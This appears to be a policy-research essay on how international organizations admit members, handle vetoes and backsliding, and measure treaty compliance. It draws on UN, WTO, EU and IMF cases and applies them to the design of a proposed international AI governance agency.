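A candidate can meet every published condition of the WTO, the OECD or the EU and still be kept out, because in practice all three admit a state only if every member agrees. Any member government can withhold its consent over a border dispute, a historical grievance or a trade deal. International lawyers have argued since the 1940s about whether members are entitled to do this.

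### The court's opinion and the package deal

Article 4 of the UN Charter opens membership to peace-loving states that accept the Charter's obligations and are able and willing to carry them out. The Security Council, where five permanent members have a veto, must recommend an applicant before the General Assembly can admit it. In 1947 the Soviet Union vetoed the applications of Italy and Finland because it wanted Bulgaria, Hungary and Romania to enter with them. The Assembly asked the International Court of Justice (ICJ), the UN's main court, whether a member could legally make its consent depend on such a condition.

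In May 1948 the ICJ advised, by nine votes to six, that a UN member cannot make its vote to admit a state depend on conditions outside Article 4 of the Charter. *Conditions of Admission of a State to Membership in the United Nations* (1948) treats the list in Article 4 as complete, so a state that meets the conditions qualifies. If members could add conditions, they would have almost unlimited discretion and the list would mean little. A demand that other states enter at the same time is a new condition, and it prevents members from judging each application on its merits.

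The opinion still left members much freedom. They could consider any fact that they could reasonably and in good faith connect with the listed conditions, and a hostile government can connect almost anything with "peace-loving". The judges also limited their answer to the reasons members give publicly, because nobody can control a voter's private reasons.

Four of the six dissenters argued jointly, in *Dissenting Opinion of Judges Basdevant, Winiarski, Sir Arnold McNair and Read* (1948), that the conditions were necessary but not sufficient. Accession needs only a declaration from the applicant, whereas admission under the Charter requires a decision by two political bodies, so the dissenters thought its drafters must have expected political judgement. They believed members could oppose an applicant for any relevant political reason as long as they acted in good faith. They also found it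 strange to let a member vote for a reason it could not mention in the debate.

The opinion was not binding and changed very little. According to a report held by the National Library of New Zealand, Australia proposed that members follow it, but the Soviet delegate, Andrei Vyshinsky, claimed it was a minority view because two judges in the majority had written separately about political considerations. In 1952 the Soviet Union vetoed five applicants in a week. It offered to stop vetoing Western-backed states such as Austria and Italy if the Council admitted five communist ones (Time's *Five More Nyets*). Only five countries joined between 1947 and 1955, according to EBSCO's *United Nations Admits Sixteen New Members*.

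A bargain of the kind the judges had advised against ended the deadlock. On 8 December 1955 the Assembly voted 52 to 2 to ask the Council to consider 18 applicants together. Five days later the Republic of China, the government in Taiwan that then held China's seat, vetoed Mongolia's application. The Soviet Union responded by vetoing all 13 non-communist applicants on the list. The next day it proposed the same list without Mongolia and Japan, the Council agreed, and the Assembly admitted the remaining 16 states that evening.

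The Council voted on each applicant separately, which let France argue that the deal respected Article 4. Australia's delegate more candidly called the deal a political necessity, according to the United Nations yearbook for 1955. Japan had to wait another year, and Mongolia until 1961, although the deal had nothing to do with either country's fitness for membership.

### Five disputes over admission

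Iran applied to the WTO in July 1996. The United States blocked the application three times between May and October 2001, the last time saying only that it was not in a position to consider it (Dawn, *Iran's bid for WTO entry blocked by US*). Al-Monitor (2016) counted 21 failed attempts in all. The United States dropped its objection on 26 May 2005, a day after Iran agreed with the EU to keep its nuclear activities suspended (The Irish Times, *WTO agrees entry talks with Iran as US drops veto*). Britain, France and Germany had offered to help with the application in return for Iran's cooperation (Dawn). Iran resumed converting uranium that August.

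The WTO then created a working party for Iran, but it could not meet because members never agreed on a chair. Iran Times' *Obama (& others) block Iran from joining WTO* (2016) reports that an American official confirmed that year that the United States opposed naming one. The newspaper doubted that this made much difference, since Iran had done little to prepare and its carmakers feared losing the protection of a 100 percent tariff. The veto may have suited opponents of membership in Iran as well as in the United States.

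Georgia used its consent to bargain over Russia's entry to the WTO. The two countries had fought a war in 2008, after which Russia recognized the breakaway Georgian regions of Abkhazia and South Ossetia as independent. Georgia objected to Russian customs posts there. A Swiss-brokered agreement, signed on 9 November 2011, provided for a private company answerable to Switzerland to monitor goods in three trade corridors, using cargo tracking (Civil.ge) and electronic data exchange (OSW's *Russian-Georgian compromise allows Russia's accession to WTO* (2011)).

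Russia joined the WTO in August 2012, but the Russian and Georgian governments did not both have contracts with a monitoring company until 2018. Georgia had given up its leverage by accepting a signed agreement before the monitoring system was working. Alexseev (2012) also writes that Moscow interpreted the agreement as a step towards recognition of Abkhazia and South Ossetia, the opposite of what Georgia wanted.

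India applied to the Nuclear Suppliers Group in May 2016, and Pakistan followed a week later. China insisted that the group first agree on common terms for all states outside the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and India has still not been admitted. China's position protects its ally Pakistan, but it also addresses complaints of favouritism that followed India's exemption from the group's export rules. In December 2016 Rafael Grossi, then an Argentine ambassador, circulated draft criteria proposing that a state outside the treaty, once admitted, should not block another from joining. Without that condition, India could have joined first and then kept Pakistan out permanently.

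North Macedonia became a candidate for the EU in 2005. Greece refused to let accession talks begin while the country called itself Macedonia, which is also the name of a Greek region. In 1995 Greece had promised in writing not to block its neighbour from joining international organizations under a provisional name. The ICJ ruled in 2011 that Greece had broken that promise by opposing the country's invitation to join NATO, but Greece did not change its position. The country changed its name in 2019. Bulgaria then blocked the talks in November 2020 over the history of the Macedonian language and nation. The talks formally opened in July 2022 on terms that included amending the constitution to mention Bulgarians. The government that took office in 2024 refused to do so without first receiving guarantees against further demands.

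The dispute between Indonesia and Israel is less well documented. Israeli media reported in April 2024 that the OECD's secretary-general had told Israel that Indonesia would need diplomatic relations with every member before it could join. Indonesia's foreign ministry denied that it planned to establish relations with Israel. In May 2025 President Prabowo Subianto offered to recognize Israel if Israel recognized a Palestinian state. Indonesia could therefore pass its technical reviews and still be blocked from joining.

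Georgia's demand concerned customs, which WTO rules cover, and China's concerned the treaty on which the nuclear export rules depend. Greece's demand that Macedonia change its name had no bearing on whether the country could apply EU law. But Greece succeeded, which may have encouraged Bulgaria to make demands of its own.

### What each voting rule does

Economists call it hold-up when someone whose consent is necessary delays to extract a concession. A voting rule that prevents hold-up can also make it harder to keep out an unsuitable applicant.

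| Rule | Example | Who can hold up an applicant | Quality control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consensus | OECD, EU, Nuclear Suppliers Group; the WTO in practice | Any member | One alert member can stop a weak applicant |
| Two-thirds vote | The WTO's founding text | Just over a third of members | Depends on how closely most members look |
| Council recommendation, then assembly vote | The UN; the IAEA | A blocking minority in either body, or one permanent member at the UN | A small council can examine an applicant closely |
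| Automatic on ratification | Chemical Weapons Convention | Nobody | None at entry; inspectors check afterwards |

When admission requires consensus, the risk that a member will block an applicant over an unrelated quarrel grows quickly with membership. Suppose each member has a 2 percent chance of having such a quarrel and using its veto to pursue it. If 32 members must all agree, there is a 48 percent chance that at least one will block the applicant. With 166 members, the size of the WTO, the chance is over 96 percent. Under a two-thirds rule, 11 of the 32 would have to object, which would almost never happen. Real quarrels are less evenly spread, so most applicants would face a smaller risk and countries with hostile neighbours a much larger one.

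The UN and the IAEA both admit members through a council and then an assembly, but no state has a veto in either of the IAEA's bodies. The UN's deadlock over admission therefore came from the permanent members' vetoes rather than from the two-stage process.

Automatic membership worked surprisingly well for Syria, which joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013, weeks after a sarin attack near Damascus. Some governments would have had a strong case for refusing Syria in an admission vote. Because no vote was required, inspectors were in the country by October, although its chemical weapons declaration proved incomplete.

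### Who would block an applicant to an AI agency

China would almost certainly block Taiwan's admission. The WTO dealt with this by letting Taiwan join as a customs territory rather than a state, and by having ministers approve China's membership a day before Taiwan's in November 2001. The United States would have similar reasons to oppose Iran, and India and Pakistan might each want to keep the other out.

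Other existing members would have commercial motives for opposing an applicant. If the agency shared out a limited supply of chips, every new member would reduce the others' allocations. A country that rented computing power to foreign laboratories might not want a cheaper competitor to gain access to the same hardware. A member with either motive could hide it by asking for another safety review.

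The most damaging veto would be one against a country with frontier laboratories. If the United States founded an agency and China applied later, the United States might veto the application because it would rather deny China chips than have inspectors in Chinese data centres. That one member's decision would keep inspectors out of China's laboratories.

### Testing the remedies

Founders could write a closed list of criteria, but the UN had one, and its deadlock over admissions lasted seven years after the International Court of Justice confirmed that the list was closed. An AI agency's criteria could be more precise. Members would find it harder to dispute an applicant's chip count than its claim to be peace-loving, but they could still vote against an applicant whose count met the requirement.

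A duty to give written reasons for opposing an applicant mainly deters governments that would be embarrassed by their real reasons. It would have helped Iran in 2001, when the United States opposed its admission without giving a reason. It would have done little for North Macedonia, because Greece and Bulgaria stated their objections openly and had voters who supported them.

A time limit would address delays like the one caused by the lack of a chair for Iran's working party. For example, the agency could be required to decide within six months of receiving complete answers from the applicant. The rule would also have to specify what happens if members miss the deadline. If the application failed automatically, a member could block it by stalling. If it succeeded automatically, the applicant might be admitted before inspectors had finished, so the time limit should be paused whenever the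 applicant withheld information.

Governments can also ignore an independent technical finding. The European Commission first recommended membership talks with North Macedonia in 2009, and they opened 13 years later. A finding would have much more effect if an applicant that passed became a member automatically unless two-thirds of members voted against it, which is close to Forethought's rule for excluding investors from its joint project. This would put more pressure on the technical staff, since governments that could no longer veto an applicant would have a reason to lobby them.

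A supermajority rule would stop one small state from holding up everyone else, but members may choose not to use it, as happens at the WTO. A government that expects to need other members' goodwill later has little reason to outvote one of them.

Another WTO remedy may suit an AI agency better. When a country joins, an existing member can declare that WTO rules will not apply between the two. The United States did this with Russia for the first four months of Russia's membership, until Congress repealed a Cold War trade restriction. Under a similar rule, a member that distrusted a newcomer could refuse to sell it chips but could not block inspections. If the United States used the opt-out, however, the newcomer might lose most of the benefits it had joined for.

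### The case for keeping a veto

A state that opens its most valuable laboratories to inspection has good reason to want a say over who joins, since each new member would help choose the officials who handle the findings. A leak of model weights would be permanent, whereas members could reconsider an unfair rejection the following year. The United States and China might both refuse to join without a say over admission.

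NATO members share military secrets, so each has a veto over new members, but they can use it to ask for things unrelated to security. Sweden applied in May 2022, and Turkey did not approve its entry until January 2024. Turkey raised a security complaint, that Sweden tolerated Kurdish militants, but it also wanted American F-16 fighter jets. Washington approved a $23 billion sale within days of the ratification.

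An AI agency could instead give members a veto over their own data. An inspected state could refuse inspectors of particular nationalities, and confidentiality rules could change only with the consent of every state hosting a frontier laboratory. This would protect members' secrets without letting one government decide whether another's data centres were inspected. The United States and China would still have to trust the agency's staff, which they might not do.

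The dissenting judges' distinction between accession and admission suggests separating inspections from membership. Any state could accede to the inspection agreement without a vote, but it would have to be admitted to get a seat on the council and access to chips. A dispute between two governments could then delay a country's admission but not its inspections. It would be difficult to persuade a country to accept inspectors without a seat. Taiwan has admitted IAEA inspectors for decades without belonging to the agency, but it relied on the United States for reactor fuel and military protection. A country with less need of an ally would probably ask for the seat or the chips before accepting inspectors.

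## Backsliding after membership is granted

A member backslides when it wholly or partly undoes what it did to be admitted. Existing members have the most influence over an applicant just before they admit it. Once it joins, they have already given it the main reward, and a government that reformed only to get in has less reason to keep its reforms. Backsliding could happen fast in an AI agency, because a state could dismiss its regulator within weeks of receiving its chips.

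Before entry, an EU candidate weighs the cost of reform against how much complying improves its chance of membership. After entry, a government compares the cost of keeping its reforms, c, with the penalty it expects for dropping them. That is the chance that other members will punish it, r, multiplied by the size of the penalty, S. If nothing else holds the reforms in place, the government keeps them only when

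r × S ≥ c

Suppose a ruling party would be 2 points worse off if it left the courts independent. If it takes them over, it faces a 5 percent chance of losing the country's EU vote, which would set it back 8 points, and a 50 percent chance of losing some EU funds, which would set it back 3. The expected penalties are 0.4 and 1.5 points, so the smaller but likelier penalty deters more. Together they come to 1.9 points, which is less than 2, so the party takes over the courts.

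### The first years after 2004

Many observers expected backsliding soon after eight former communist countries joined the EU in 2004. Levitz and Pop-Eleches (2010), in *Why No Backsliding?*, looked for it in data on 28 post-communist countries from 1990 to 2007. They measured yearly changes in each country's scores for democracy, courts, corruption and government effectiveness, and controlled for historical differences such as religious heritage.

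After joining, the new members still improved faster than other post-communist countries on political rights, elections, government effectiveness and control of corruption. But they generally improved more slowly than they had as candidates, and their politics became less stable. Levitz and Pop-Eleches call this "coasting along".

They think other kinds of influence partly replaced the promise of membership. Countries that received more EU aid made faster progress on democracy and government effectiveness, though not on corruption. Countries whose citizens travelled more, or worked in Western Europe in larger numbers, did better on corruption and the rule of law. A 2008 survey of 1,200 Bulgarians may explain this, since those with more experience of the West were less satisfied with their government's efforts against crime and corruption.

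Levitz and Pop-Eleches's study covers at most four years of membership. Its evidence that EU conditions caused the earlier reforms also became much weaker once they accounted for the EU choosing promising candidates. If the EU had mostly selected countries that already wanted to reform, those countries would have had few unwanted reforms to reverse.

New members also obeyed EU law well. Sedelmeier's *After conditionality* (2008) found from infringement data that nearly all the new members complied better than nearly all the old ones in the first four years after joining. Börzel and Sedelmeier later found that newcomers complied better than existing members after three of the EU's four enlargements. The exception was the southern enlargement of the 1980s, which brought in Greece, Spain and Portugal.

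Sedelmeier (2016), in *Compliance after Conditionality*, attributes the eastern members' compliance record to the accession process. In preparing to join, their governments built offices able to turn thousands of EU rules into national law and came to see compliance as part of being a good member, a view that is much weaker in the older member states.

The record on corruption, measured over a longer period, was worse. Kartal's *Preventing Backsliding in Post-Communist Europe* (2016) studied 27 countries from 1995 to 2012 and found substantial reversals in most eastern members.

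### Hungary and Poland

Viktor Orbán's Fidesz party won two-thirds of the seats in Hungary's parliament in April 2010. By the end of the year it had passed laws that put broadcasters and the press under a Media Council whose members it alone had chosen. In 2011 it enlarged the Constitutional Court from 11 judges to 15 and adopted a new constitution without opposition support. It also cut the retirement age for judges from 70 to 62, which forced out more than 200. In 2018 owners friendly to the government gave more than 400 news outlets to a single foundation.

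Poland followed after the Law and Justice party won the October 2015 election. That December the new parliament put its own judges on the Constitutional Tribunal, three of them in seats that the previous parliament had lawfully filled. A law of January 2016 let the treasury minister appoint the heads of public television and radio. In December 2017 parliament took over choosing the 15 judges on the council that nominates judges.

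Freedom House, the American organization whose scores Levitz and Pop-Eleches had used, downgraded Hungary from "free" to "partly free" in 2019. Hungary was the first EU member to receive that rating.

### Why the findings differ

The optimistic studies mostly cover the years before these governments took office, so they could not have detected the damage. They also measured different things. Infringement data show whether a country has put EU directives into national law and follows them, which a government can do on time while packing its constitutional court.

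Hungary's media law illustrates the gap. The Commission objected to it, and in early 2011 Hungary amended the parts that conflicted with EU broadcasting rules. The Media Council stayed as it was, because EU law did not regulate who sat on it. When Hungary lowered the retirement age for judges, the Commission likewise had to challenge the change as age discrimination. It won in November 2012, but many of the judges never got their old posts back.

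Technical rules, such as a new standard for food labels, also have little effect on a ruling party's chances of re-election. Control of courts and television does affect them, and the EU had least influence there, as with Slovakia under Mečiar. The Heinrich Böll Foundation's *Europe after the Eastern Enlargement of the European Union* (2014) adds that before entry, parties returning to power in Slovakia and Croatia had to keep earlier reforms, because voters would have punished them for endangering accession. After entry, the parties no longer had to fear that punishment.

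An AI agency should expect the same split. Its members would probably keep filing compute declarations, which is routine work for officials, but they would be more tempted to weaken a regulator that had just stopped a national champion's training run.

### Sixteen years of reports on Bulgaria and Romania

The EU had doubts about Bulgaria and Romania when it admitted them in January 2007, so it kept monitoring them. The Commission set four benchmarks for Romania and six for Bulgaria, covering the courts and corruption in both countries and organized crime in Bulgaria. It reported on them at least once a year. The Commission could also have let other members stop recognizing the two countries' court judgments during the first three years, but it never did.

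The European Commission's monitoring of Romania was supposed to be temporary. The Commission formally ended it in September 2023, after Romania had met all the commitments in the Commission's reports, according to Mediafax's *Zece ani de probă. Ce reguli noi pregătește UE pentru Muntenegru*.

In their early assessment, *Monitoring, Money and Migrants*, Levitz and Pop-Eleches found that reform in the two countries had slowed but not reversed. Their paths did not differ significantly from those of neighbours that had joined in 2004 without such monitoring. The monitoring may have made up for a weaker start or made little difference.

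Romania later tested the reports' influence. In January 2017 the government issued a decree that would have decriminalized some abuses of office, then withdrew it after huge protests. In 2018 it removed the chief anti-corruption prosecutor, Laura Codruța Kövesi, whose work the Commission had praised. The most painful penalty came from outside the monitoring system, when the Netherlands and other governments cited the reports in keeping Romania and Bulgaria out of the Schengen area, where people cross borders without passport checks. Both countries became full members only in January 2025.

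### Suspending votes and withholding money

Article 7 of the Treaty on European Union lets governments suspend a member's voting rights for a serious and persistent breach of the EU's values. All the other members must first agree that the breach exists. The Commission started the procedure against Poland in December 2017, and the European Parliament started it against Hungary in September 2018. Each country could count on the other's veto, and neither lost its vote. The Commission closed Poland's case in May 2024, after a change of government.

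Financial penalties worked somewhat better. From October 2021 the EU's Court of Justice fined Poland €1 million a day for keeping a chamber that disciplined judges, and the Commission deducted the fines from Poland's EU payments. Poland abolished the chamber in 2022, though critics thought its replacement was little better.

In December 2020 the EU also adopted a regulation that ties its budget to the rule of law. The Council, where national ministers vote, can suspend payments if a breach seriously risks affecting how a country spends EU money. Suspension requires a qualified majority, normally 55 percent of member states with 65 percent of the population, so a country cannot rely on a single ally to block it. Hungary and Poland challenged the regulation in court and lost in February 2022. That December the Council used it to suspend about €6.3 billion for Hungary. Because EU funds expire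 if a country does not use them in time, Hungary permanently lost about €1 billion of this at the end of 2024.

Separate conditions on fundamental rights and on the EU's pandemic recovery fund blocked larger sums for both Hungary and Poland. Hungary strengthened its judges' self-governing council in 2023, and the Commission released €10.2 billion that December, a day before a summit at which Orbán could have vetoed membership talks with Ukraine. Critics suspected that the Commission released the money so that he would not use his veto. In February 2024 the Commission cleared the way for Poland to receive up to €137 billion after a new government presented a plan to repair the courts, although President Andrzej Duda, an ally of the previous government, could still veto the necessary laws.

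Withholding money therefore secured some reforms in Hungary, but it did not make either government give up control of the institutions that kept it in power. Ending that control took an election in both countries: Law and Justice lost its majority in Poland in October 2023, and Orbán left office after Hungary's 2026 election.

### Ten years of probation for Montenegro

The EU now wants to write stronger penalties into the treaties by which states join. The Commission called for this in November 2025, and CeSPI's *The European Commission is preparing new proposals to reform the enlargement process* (2026) reports that five of the EU's six founding members also asked for stronger safeguards. On 6 October 2026 the Commission proposed letting members suspend a newcomer's voting rights during its first 15 years if it stopped respecting the EU's values, according to The Straits Times' *EU Commission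 floats safeguards against democratic backsliding by new members*.

Earlier accession treaties also had safeguard clauses. According to Mediafax's *UE vrea să evite un nou „caz Ungaria”* (2026), those for the 2004 entrants lasted three years and had little effect. None of them covered voting rights.

In November, ambassadors from the member states broadly backed a shorter, ten-year probation as the basis for Montenegro's treaty, according to Euronews' *Montenegro faces 10-year probation period after joining EU* (2026). The Commission's draft text, which governments discussed on 24 November, allows a five-year extension. Antena 3's *Comisia Europeană vrea să monitorizeze Muntenegru încă 10 ani după ce aderă* reported that the draft also adds monitoring after entry, which Germany, France and the Netherlands had requested. These terms are not yet in any signed treaty.

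Governments still disagree about who could trigger the penalty. The Commission wants its proposals to take effect unless a qualified majority votes to stop them. A group of states that includes Italy and Austria thinks this would give the Commission too much power. Ireland, which chairs the Council's meetings, suggested requiring a qualified majority to approve the penalty.

The choice would make a large difference. Germany, France and the Netherlands have about 38 percent of the EU's population. Under the Commission's rule and the usual thresholds, those three and any fourth country could prevent a Commission proposal from being rejected. Under Ireland's rule, the same proposal would need the support of about 15 countries. The Commission had also wanted its rule in the 2020 budget regulation, but governments removed it.

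Luke Dimitrios Spieker (2026), in *Preparing for a Wider (But More Unequal) Union*, calls the clauses an Article 7 procedure for latecomers "at a discount", with a broader scope and lower thresholds, and argues that they violate the equality of member states and of EU citizens. He also doubts that an accession treaty can include such clauses, since it may only adjust the EU's existing treaties. Montenegro cannot negotiate the clauses, according to the Bulgarian news site Vesti.bg, so it must accept them or give up membership.

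The trigger is also vague. It covers breaches of "sincere cooperation", members' duty to help one another carry out EU tasks. Vesti.bg reports that some governments fear this could be used against a small country that was only defending its interests. Supporters can reply that a ten-year probation is temporary and that Article 7 failed against the members it was meant for, but such a failure is also a reason to repair Article 7 for everyone.

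### Benefits that an AI agency could stop

Many benefits of EU membership, such as free trade and the right to work abroad, are hard to withdraw without expelling a country. An AI agency could choose benefits that are easier to withdraw.

| Benefit | How the agency could stop it | What the state would keep |
|---|---|---|
| Remote access to models | Close the accounts | Whatever its users had learned or copied |
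| Computing power in another country | End the rental | Models it had already trained and downloaded |
| Chips in yearly instalments | Cancel the next delivery | Chips already delivered |
| Chips that need a regular digital licence | Refuse to renew the licence | Any chips its engineers could unlock |
| A share of revenue | Withhold the next payment | Money already paid |
| A vote | Suspend it | Rules it had helped to pass |

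Chip licences would be the most powerful of these tools and probably the least welcome. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over fears that its H20 chips could be tracked or switched off remotely, which Nvidia denied. A government might reasonably refuse to run its hospitals on hardware that a foreign council could disable. The agency could reduce this concern by requiring licences only for large training clusters.

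The outcome when members do nothing also matters. Under the EU's budget regulation, a country keeps its EU funds until enough governments vote to suspend them. If an AI agency's certificates expired every two years, a country would lose its benefits unless it passed a new review, and a friendly government could not protect it by abstaining or by vetoing a penalty.

The UN Security Council has used a similar device. Under the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran, UN sanctions were to return 30 days after a participant complained, unless the Council voted to keep them lifted. Britain, France and Germany complained in August 2025, and the sanctions returned the next month. Russia and China could not veto the sanctions' return, but they refuse to recognize it.

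If members had to vote to renew each expiring certificate, a hostile member could use every review to repeat the unrelated demands that hold up admissions. The agency's technical staff should therefore renew a certificate automatically when a state passes its review, and members should be able to overrule them only by a large majority. The reviews would have to test for definite events, such as a refusal to admit inspectors within 24 hours, because members would have the same quarrels over a standard as loose as "sincere cooperation".

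If founders also had to renew their certificates, the agency would avoid the inequality that Spieker criticizes. Members would then learn about a weakened regulator in the United States as well as in a country that joined last year. Without penalties, however, the reviews could become as ineffective as the WTO's yearly review of China.

Any suspension should leave inspections in place. A state that lost its chips might shut inspectors out in retaliation, so the agency could restore benefits in stages as access resumed.

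### What the agency could not take back

A state that has learned to build frontier systems keeps that ability no matter what the agency withdraws. Its engineers still know how they trained the last model, and it still has copies of the weights. North Korea similarly kept its knowledge of plutonium production after it announced its withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

Delivering chips in instalments would protect against backsliding less than it seems to. Suppose the agency promised a middle-income country 20,000 H100s over five years, and the country shut out inspectors after two deliveries. In about 35 hours, the 8,000 chips it kept could reach the training limit that Scher and colleagues propose, and they could do so 250 times in the following year. Cancelling the other 12,000 chips would matter more if the danger came only from much larger runs, since the country would fall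 behind as the frontier advanced.

The agency could start with remote access to models and offer its other benefits in order of how much AI capability they transfer, from least to most. A share of revenue would come first, then rented computing power abroad, and chips on the country's own territory only after several clean reviews. This would frustrate applicants that want their own AI industry, and some might buy chips elsewhere if a rival supplier scrutinized them less.

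None of this would do much to hold the United States or China to their promises, because both can already build frontier models without the agency's help. Each would have to be deterred by the fear that if it broke the rules, the other would resume training too. Inspectors could make that threat more believable by reporting violations quickly, but a government that thought it could win the race might break the rules anyway.

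## Statistical studies of who joins and whether conditions change behaviour

India's flight inspectors and Hungary's courts show how single governments responded to outside pressure, but either case could be unusual. Statistical studies compare many states at once, and their main difficulty is selection bias. Because governments choose which treaties to join, researchers can conclude that a treaty changed states' behaviour when it only attracted states already inclined to comply.

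### Easy music and shallow treaties

Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, used a story about school orchestras to explain the problem. A school district cuts rehearsals by 75 percent. A member of its board attends fifteen concerts there and fifteen in a rival district that made no cuts, counts the mistakes, and finds equally few in both. She concludes that rehearsals are a waste of money, but the orchestras with less practice may have switched to easier music.

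Governments also choose which rules to negotiate, and they rarely spend years on rules they expect to break. Downs and his co-authors therefore proposed judging a treaty by its depth of cooperation, meaning how much it changes what states would otherwise have done. High compliance with a shallow treaty is little guide to compliance with a deep one, because the temptation to cheat grows with depth. In their example, two countries start with tariffs of 100 percent. Two periods of retaliation against a country that cheats are enough to sustain a treaty that cuts tariffs by 5 percent, but even permanent retaliation could not sustain a cut of more than about 37 percent.

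### The IMF's currency rules

The best-known statistical test concerns the International Monetary Fund (IMF), which lends to governments in financial trouble. Article VIII of its founding agreement requires governments that accept it to let people obtain foreign currency for ordinary payments such as imports and interest. A government can join the IMF without accepting Article VIII and keep its existing restrictions indefinitely. Acceptance is permanent, but the IMF offers no direct reward for it and rarely punishes violations.

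Simmons (2000), in *International Law and State Behavior*, used yearly records for 133 countries from 1967 to 1997 and controlled for economic growth, the balance of payments, IMF loans, swings in trade prices and the time since a country last restricted payments. A country that had not accepted the IMF's Article VIII had an 87 percent chance of restricting payments, compared with 69 percent for an otherwise identical country that had accepted it. The gap peaked at about 27 percentage points two years after a country lifted its restrictions and had almost vanished after six. Simmons thought governments complied to protect their reputation with investors and traders, who could take their business elsewhere.

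She controlled only for factors measured in the data. She acknowledged that a country's decision to accept Article VIII depended partly on its circumstances, and that her estimate did not account for this.

Five years later, von Stein's *Do Treaties Constrain or Screen?* (2005) reanalysed the same records. Countries under Article VIII restricted payments in 26 percent of yearly observations and other countries in 76 percent. Simmons's controls had already explained much of this 50-point gap, and von Stein suspected that unmeasured differences explained much of the rest. Among countries that eventually accepted the rule, the share with restrictions fell from 70 to 31 percent over roughly the four years before they accepted it. The fall came before acceptance partly because IMF staff usually pressed a government to remove its restrictions before urging it to accept the legal duty.

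To separate the treaty's effect from the governments' attitudes, von Stein modelled the two decisions together. In simplified form, a government

accepts Article VIII if A + u > 0, and

restricts payments if B + e > 0

A and B are the measured factors, such as growth and trade. Everything else, such as how strongly ministers believe in open markets, is in u and e. An ordinary regression assumes that u and e are unrelated. But if ministers who believe in open markets are both more eager to accept the rule and less inclined to restrict payments, u and e are negatively correlated, and the regression will attribute the effect of those beliefs to the treaty.

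Von Stein estimated the correlation at −0.53 among countries that had accepted, on a scale from −1 to 1. She then predicted how a typical country that had not accepted would have behaved if it had. Accepting would have made it 13 percentage points less likely to restrict payments in the first year after lifting restrictions, and would have made almost no difference after that. Selection accounted for 31 to 95 percent of the effect that the ordinary method had found. She concluded that Article VIII mainly screened countries, because the political effort of qualifying deterred governments that would not have complied.

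Simmons and Hopkins (2005), in *The Constraining Power of International Treaties*, replied that a treaty can screen and constrain at once. Governments that do not intend to comply will avoid a promise if breaking it would harm them, so a treaty may screen because it constrains. They also argued that a government might lift its restrictions early because it plans to accept the rule, making the early change part of the treaty's effect. This matters for accession conditions, which are meant to change behaviour before entry. A study that measured only what happened after Slovakia joined the EU would miss the reforms the country made to get in.

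Von Stein had anticipated part of this argument. About two years after accepting, countries began restricting payments again somewhat more often, which is odd if they were trying to build a reputation. Countries that eventually accepted had also behaved differently from those that never did, long before they accepted.

Simmons and Hopkins's stronger statistical objection was that von Stein's model included a marker for every year after a country accepted Article VIII, which by definition appeared only for countries that had accepted. When a variable predicts an outcome perfectly, the method has no reliable best estimate. The model gave 1,232 of about 3,100 observations a probability of acceptance above 99.9999 percent.

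They also reran her model without the correction for selection and left everything else unchanged.

| Years since last restriction | Estimated effect without the correction | Estimated effect with it | 95% confidence interval with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 13.7 points | 9.8 points | 5.9 to 14.2 |
| 1 | 16.4 points | 12.9 points | −3.5 to 28.5 |
| 2 | 2.3 points | 1.2 points | −5.7 to 8.8 |

The correction removed only about four points in each of the first two years. Most of the remaining difference from Simmons's original result came from other choices, mainly how each model accounted for the time since the last restriction. This is a weaker defence of the treaty than it might seem, because the estimated effect depends on technical decisions that reasonable researchers make differently.

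Simmons and Hopkins then used matching, which compares each country that had accepted the rule with a similar one that had not and drops countries without a close counterpart. Their estimates were close to Simmons's original ones. In one matched sample, restrictions fell only from 70.5 to 65.9 percent in the four years before acceptance, far less than von Stein had found. Matching depends less on the exact form of the model, but it can match countries only on recorded characteristics, so it can't rule out that ministers' beliefs explain the result. Its estimates also don't apply to the countries it drops.

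The IMF's Article VIII probably made some difference in the first year or two after a country lifted its restrictions, when the country was most likely to reimpose them, but estimates of the effect range from about 10 to 27 percentage points. Simmons and von Stein agree that the effect later faded to almost nothing.

### Strict entry and growth in the WTO

Few outsiders bargained over Article VIII, so it is poor evidence of what negotiated entry terms achieve. The GATT and the WTO are better evidence because some countries had to reform before joining, while former colonies could join with hardly any conditions.

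Tang and Wei, in *The Value of Making Commitments Externally*, found that joining raised income only for countries that went through rigorous accession procedures, and that the commitments helped most where governance was poor. They compared growth in the years around each accession with growth at other times and in other countries. Brotto, Jakubik and colleagues (2024), in *Committing to Grow*, report that Tang and Wei covered 42 accessions and found economies about 20 percent larger in the long run. But countries that faced strict procedures also differed from former colonies in many other ways, so part of the gain may reflect the kind of country that joined.

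In an IMF working paper, Brotto and his co-authors measured each applicant's progress through the negotiations. For each year, they divided the number of members' questions the applicant had answered so far by the number it eventually answered. An applicant that had answered 600 of an eventual 1,200 questions would score 0.5 that year. Viet Nam answered 3,511 questions in all and Ecuador 111. Applicants that answered more questions also tended to pass more laws, with a correlation of 0.77.

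One study covered 150 developing and formerly communist economies from 1951 to 2019. It controlled for investment, trade, the previous year's income, lasting differences between countries and events that affected every country in the same year. Negotiating entry was associated with growth about 1.5 percentage points a year faster than expected. The 16 countries with the shortest negotiations grew only about 0.5 points faster.

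Comoros makes it more plausible that members' questions lead to reform. Members repeatedly asked about its state monopoly on rice imports. The government resisted at first, then abolished the monopoly by decree in June 2023 and joined the following year. This sequence is better evidence than a growth rate that the joining process constrains governments, though it cannot show that Comoros would otherwise have kept the monopoly.

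In the main result, the growth estimate meets only a lenient standard of statistical significance, although it meets the usual one when six extreme cases are left out. Some of the later growth was probably recovery from economic decline. Average income per person shrank by 2 percent a year in the five years before countries applied and grew by 3 percent in the five years after. Seventeen of the 32 entrants were formerly communist states in Europe, the former Soviet Union or Mongolia, and many applied in the 1990s after their economies had collapsed. Controlling for the previous year's income should remove some of the effect of this recovery, but perhaps not all of it.

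The measure of progress also covers only countries that finished joining, so applicants such as Uzbekistan, which has answered hundreds of questions without becoming a member, count as having made no progress. If governments with stagnant economies are more likely to abandon their applications, the remaining countries will make negotiations look more beneficial than they are. Brotto and colleagues report that their results hold when they use an outside influence on accession to separate cause from effect, and that they pass tests designed to expose false findings. These checks don't replace a record of what failed applicants did.

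In *An Empirical Assessment of the Economic Effects of WTO Accession* (2017), Chemutai and Escaith, who were both at the WTO, measured the content of the commitments instead. They gave a commitment more weight if most entrants had to make promises on the same subject. This is a questionable way to measure strictness. China's special rule on import surges was among the harshest terms any entrant accepted, but it would count for little because almost no other entrant had one.

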